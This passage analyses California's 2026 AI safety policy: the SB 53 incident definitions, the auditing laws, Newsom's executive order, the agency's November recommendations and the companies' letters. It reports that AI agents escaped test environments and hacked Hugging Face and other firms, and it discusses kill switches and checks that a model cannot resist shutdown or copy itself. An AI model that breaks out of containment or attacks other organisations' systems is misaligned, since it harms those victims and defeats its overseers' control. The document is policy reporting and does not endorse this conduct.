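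Officials may have known more than the public did. Companies can report more incidents than the law requires, and they could have mentioned escaped agents in their regular summaries of risks from internal use. The Office of Emergency Services receives both the reports and the summaries, and Newsom later told the Government Operations Agency to consult that office. Confidential evidence could therefore have influenced the November proposals, but the state hasn't mentioned any in what it has published about them.

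Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, and sued the company in November, seeking to hold it legally responsible for its agents' attacks. An investigator can subpoena test logs and internal messages that a company never had to report. But any documents he obtains may stay confidential for a long time, and he doesn't have to tell the Legislature what he learns from the case.

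AI Central argues that the incidents looked much less alarming when considered individually. A spam filter caught the murder tip before anyone read it, and Wikimedia said the agents had not altered any content that the public sees. The newsletter also criticizes news coverage for not showing how often agents run without trouble. That criticism is fair, and NHTSA had the same problem with its crash reports, which don't include mileage. It also supports regular reporting, since legislators would learn more from a steady count of incidents, with some measure of how much companies use their agents, than from a run of headlines.

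### The two auditing laws

On September 9, Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, and SB 813 sets up a framework for the audits.

The hacks may have helped SB 813 to pass, but they don't explain why legislators wrote it. The Senate had already approved it by 31 votes to 7 when an Assembly committee considered it on July 1, ten days before the attack on Hugging Face began. The staff analysis, Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), describes the bill as it stood then. A seven-member commission would have included company representatives, an academic, the head of the state accountancy board and the Attorney General. It would have published two kinds of standard:

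- a minimum compliance standard, for checking whether an AI system obeys state law
- an advanced safety standard, for systems that go well beyond the legal minimum

Auditors able to judge systems against the advanced standard could become "independent verification organizations".

That version had a better process for revision than SB 53. The commission would have reviewed its standards at least once a year and could have revised them itself. But the standards applied to audits, and the bill didn't require any developer to get one. A company that failed to meet a standard would not have been liable for that alone. Legislators changed the bill before passing it, and the Government Operations Agency now develops the criteria for verification organizations.

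### The September order

Newsom signed State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on September 18. He told the Government Operations Agency to publish those criteria by May 1, 2027, and to carry out its first duties under the other auditing law by December 1, 2027. He also gave the agency until November 16 to advise, with the help of national experts, on whether four changes to state law were feasible and likely to work:

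1. Large developers would have to host a verification organization in their labs for periodic audits.
2. The safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers file would need independent verification.
3. Frontier models would need a "kill switch", and an outside organization would keep checking that it worked.
4. The definition of a critical safety incident would cover a range of losses of control, including the recent ones.

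The governor justified the order by citing "revelations" that people had apparently tried to make bioweapons with AI and that agents had hacked other companies, sometimes undetected for months. He mentioned no report filed under SB 53. The Governor of California's press release, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026), says the definition should include incidents "such as the Hugging Face attack".

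On the fourth question, the law contributed to its own revision, though in a way its drafters had not planned. Officials learned of the attack from other sources, but because SB 53 had a written threshold, they could check the attack against it and find that it fell outside. Without SB 53, the hacks would still have alarmed people, but they would not have shown that a particular clause needed rewriting.

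The other ideas, outside audits and a kill switch, were both in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. CalMatters describes the order as a response to public alarm and notes that Newsom is a likely presidential contender in 2028. He had political reasons to act in September regardless of the proposals' merits, and the incidents made it easier for him to return to measures he had rejected.

He also wanted the work done quickly. The agency had 59 days to cover four subjects and finished on time. SB 53 gave the Department of Technology, part of the same agency, 15 months to report on three definitions.

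### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked for

OpenAI called for changes to SB 53 after the Hugging Face attack. It wanted companies to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information, which closely describes the attack. Engadget calls this a reversal because OpenAI had opposed "the bill" in 2024. That must mean SB 1047, since Wiener did not write SB 53 until 2025.

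Anthropic had changed its position before the hacks. In 2024 it favored outside testing but wanted industry and government to work out the details gradually. The Assembly analysis quotes a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that it was time to go beyond transparency. He proposed rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, under which qualified outsiders would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Regulators could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

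Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote to Newsom in October, and *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026) compares their letters. The companies agreed on wider incident reporting, including cases in which a model gets around its safeguards or exceeds its authority, but differed on how to stop a dangerous model and how to organize the checks.

| | Anthropic, October 15 | OpenAI, October 20 |
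| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping a model | The Attorney General could ask a court to suspend it after outside reviewers confirm a catastrophic risk | Developers must build emergency shutdown mechanisms and use them |
| Outside checks | Evaluators see the most capable models and internal information | A yearly audit of compliance, and separate technical tests when serious risks appear |
| Payment or standards | A common fund run by the state pays the evaluators | California and the federal standards institute, NIST, write common standards |

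OpenAI objected to the phrase "kill switch" because no single button can stop every AI system. Depending on the case, a company might have to stop a training run, isolate one agent or cut off its internet access. OpenAI also wanted each duty to fall on whoever controls the relevant operation, which may be the developer, a cloud provider or a business using the model. Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, often can't disable copies that other people are running.

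The support of these two companies matters because industry opposition led to audits and a broader definition of incidents being removed from SB 53 in 2025. But several technology trade associations opposed SB 813.

### "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond"

The Government Operations Agency dated its report November 16, and Newsom released it two days later. Four outside experts advised on it: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who studies how law can govern AI; Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who advised the federal AI Safety Institute.

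*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) reports that models have escaped test environments in dozens of recent incidents and that companies are trying to use AI to build new AI. It warns that without strict checks, both could make accidents more frequent and eventually leave people unable to see or control how AI is developed. The agency concluded that the state should set baseline safety requirements, because companies should not write their own rules.

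| Subject | SB 53 now | November proposal | Earlier version in California |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety standards | Large developers write and publish their own frameworks | The state sets minimum standards | SB 1047 required safety precautions |
| Outside checks | None | Licensed organizations test models throughout training, development and use | SB 1047, and the July 2025 draft of SB 53 |
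| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 48 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent catastrophe, and for more kinds of incident | The July 2025 draft covered more kinds of incident |
| Shutdown | No power | Companies must show that they can shut a model down, and the state can order it in an emergency | SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut models down |
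| AI that builds its successors | No rule | Companies disclose the computing power they use to automate AI development, and the state can cap such work | None |

Other recommendations listed by CalMatters would extend whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees. The state would license auditors and could revoke a license if an auditor lost its independence or lacked expertise. It would also consider assigning auditors to companies. At a state Senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that the labs would keep working with them.

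Most of the published details are about emergency shutdowns. The developer would have to act first, using a plan made with its cloud providers. Outside testers would regularly check that a model couldn't resist the shutdown or copy itself to another server. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's report *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, the state would step in only if the developer failed or refused to contain a grave danger.

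Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control to order a shutdown, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order when the danger passed. After each shutdown, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate and update its safety guidance, but this review could not change the law.

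The 2026 incidents strongly support the proposal to widen the definition of an incident, because the existing definition excluded the attack that prompted the review. The case for a shutdown power is weaker. OpenAI needed about a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended to work out that its own agents were probably responsible, so no official could have ordered it to stop them in time. The case for a 48-hour deadline is also weaker, because a deadline doesn't help if the company hasn't noticed the problem. Monitoring during tests, which OpenAI requested, deals more directly with what went wrong in July.

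The proposed cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors, is based on a forecast. No incident has shown the danger, and by the time one did, it might be too late to respond. The agency faced a clear case of the evidence dilemma and chose to prepare early. It paired the cap with a disclosure rule so that the state would at least learn how much computing power companies devote to this work.

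The agency also answered one of the questions that SB 53 assigned to the Department of Technology. According to AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI, the agency recommends that heavy spending on AI research make a company a "large frontier developer" even if its revenue is low. The department's recommendation on that definition is due six weeks later. If the department wanted to keep the test based on revenue alone, it would have to disagree publicly with the agency it belongs to.

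The recommendations cover only catastrophic risks and leave out discrimination, job losses and harm to children. Advisers on the recommendations told CalMatters that a system of licensed auditors would make it easier to test for those harms later.

### What the Carnegie study says implementation needs

Eight days before Newsom released the report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues published their Carnegie study on how to put SB 53 into practice. They regard the law as a first step that "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They think three early choices will affect how California manages AI risks for years: which companies the law covers, how detailed their safety frameworks must be, and how officials sort the information they receive about incidents.

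The third choice becomes more important if California widens the definition. An office can read each report closely if it receives only reports of deaths and catastrophes, but if it also receives one every time an agent leaves its test environment, it has to decide quickly which are urgent. NHTSA had the same problem with reports of minor collisions. Developers disclosed incidents throughout the autumn of 2026, so a wider duty could produce a steady flow of reports within weeks of taking effect.

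Vague frameworks also limit what an auditor can do. If a company promises only to "assess risks appropriately", an auditor can hardly find that it broke its promise. More detailed frameworks would make verification more useful even without new state standards, and the Legislature could require that detail without giving an agency more power.

Singer, Ziosi and their co-authors say California still needs more and better organizations to evaluate models, must make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents, and has to respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. The November proposals address all three. The main difference is that the study relies more on developers, while the proposals would require them to meet a state minimum as well as follow their own frameworks.

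The study's contributors have moved between institutions that will have to deal with these questions. Michael Chen now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Dean Ball, an adviser, is at OpenAI. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 working group while heading the Carnegie Endowment, is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. People who make such moves can bring what they have learned into government faster than a yearly report can, but the moves also mean that a small circle with industry ties interprets much of the evidence.

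### Reactions and the next session

Cuéllar said Anthropic was encouraged that the report advanced the discussion of independent evaluation. Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) collects praise from safety groups, selected by Newsom's office. It also includes a reservation from Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, who pointed out that the agency had left the Legislature to decide who chooses and pays the verification organizations. He thought that was a good sign, but those choices will largely determine whether the organizations are independent.

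The federal government's objection is more basic. President Trump called the demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy", and in late September he signed a voluntary safety accord with the leaders of six technology companies. He has also tried to block state AI laws by executive order, so California might have to defend a new law in court. Newsom says he is going ahead because the federal government has not acted. No federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents.

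Governor-elect Xavier Becerra called the report a starting point and said he would move quickly with the Legislature to pass standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". His list did not mention a cap on AI that builds its successors. He promised to adjust the rules further "where the evidence says we need to".

AVERI urged Newsom to call a special legislative session, as Newsom himself had suggested in September. Without one, legislators could not introduce bills until they returned to Sacramento on December 7, so no bill existed by early December. Wiener, who wrote SB 53, will not be in the legislature to carry one because he won Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress in November. He has promised to introduce an AI safety bill in Congress. Becerra takes office in January, when the first reports under SB 53 are due.
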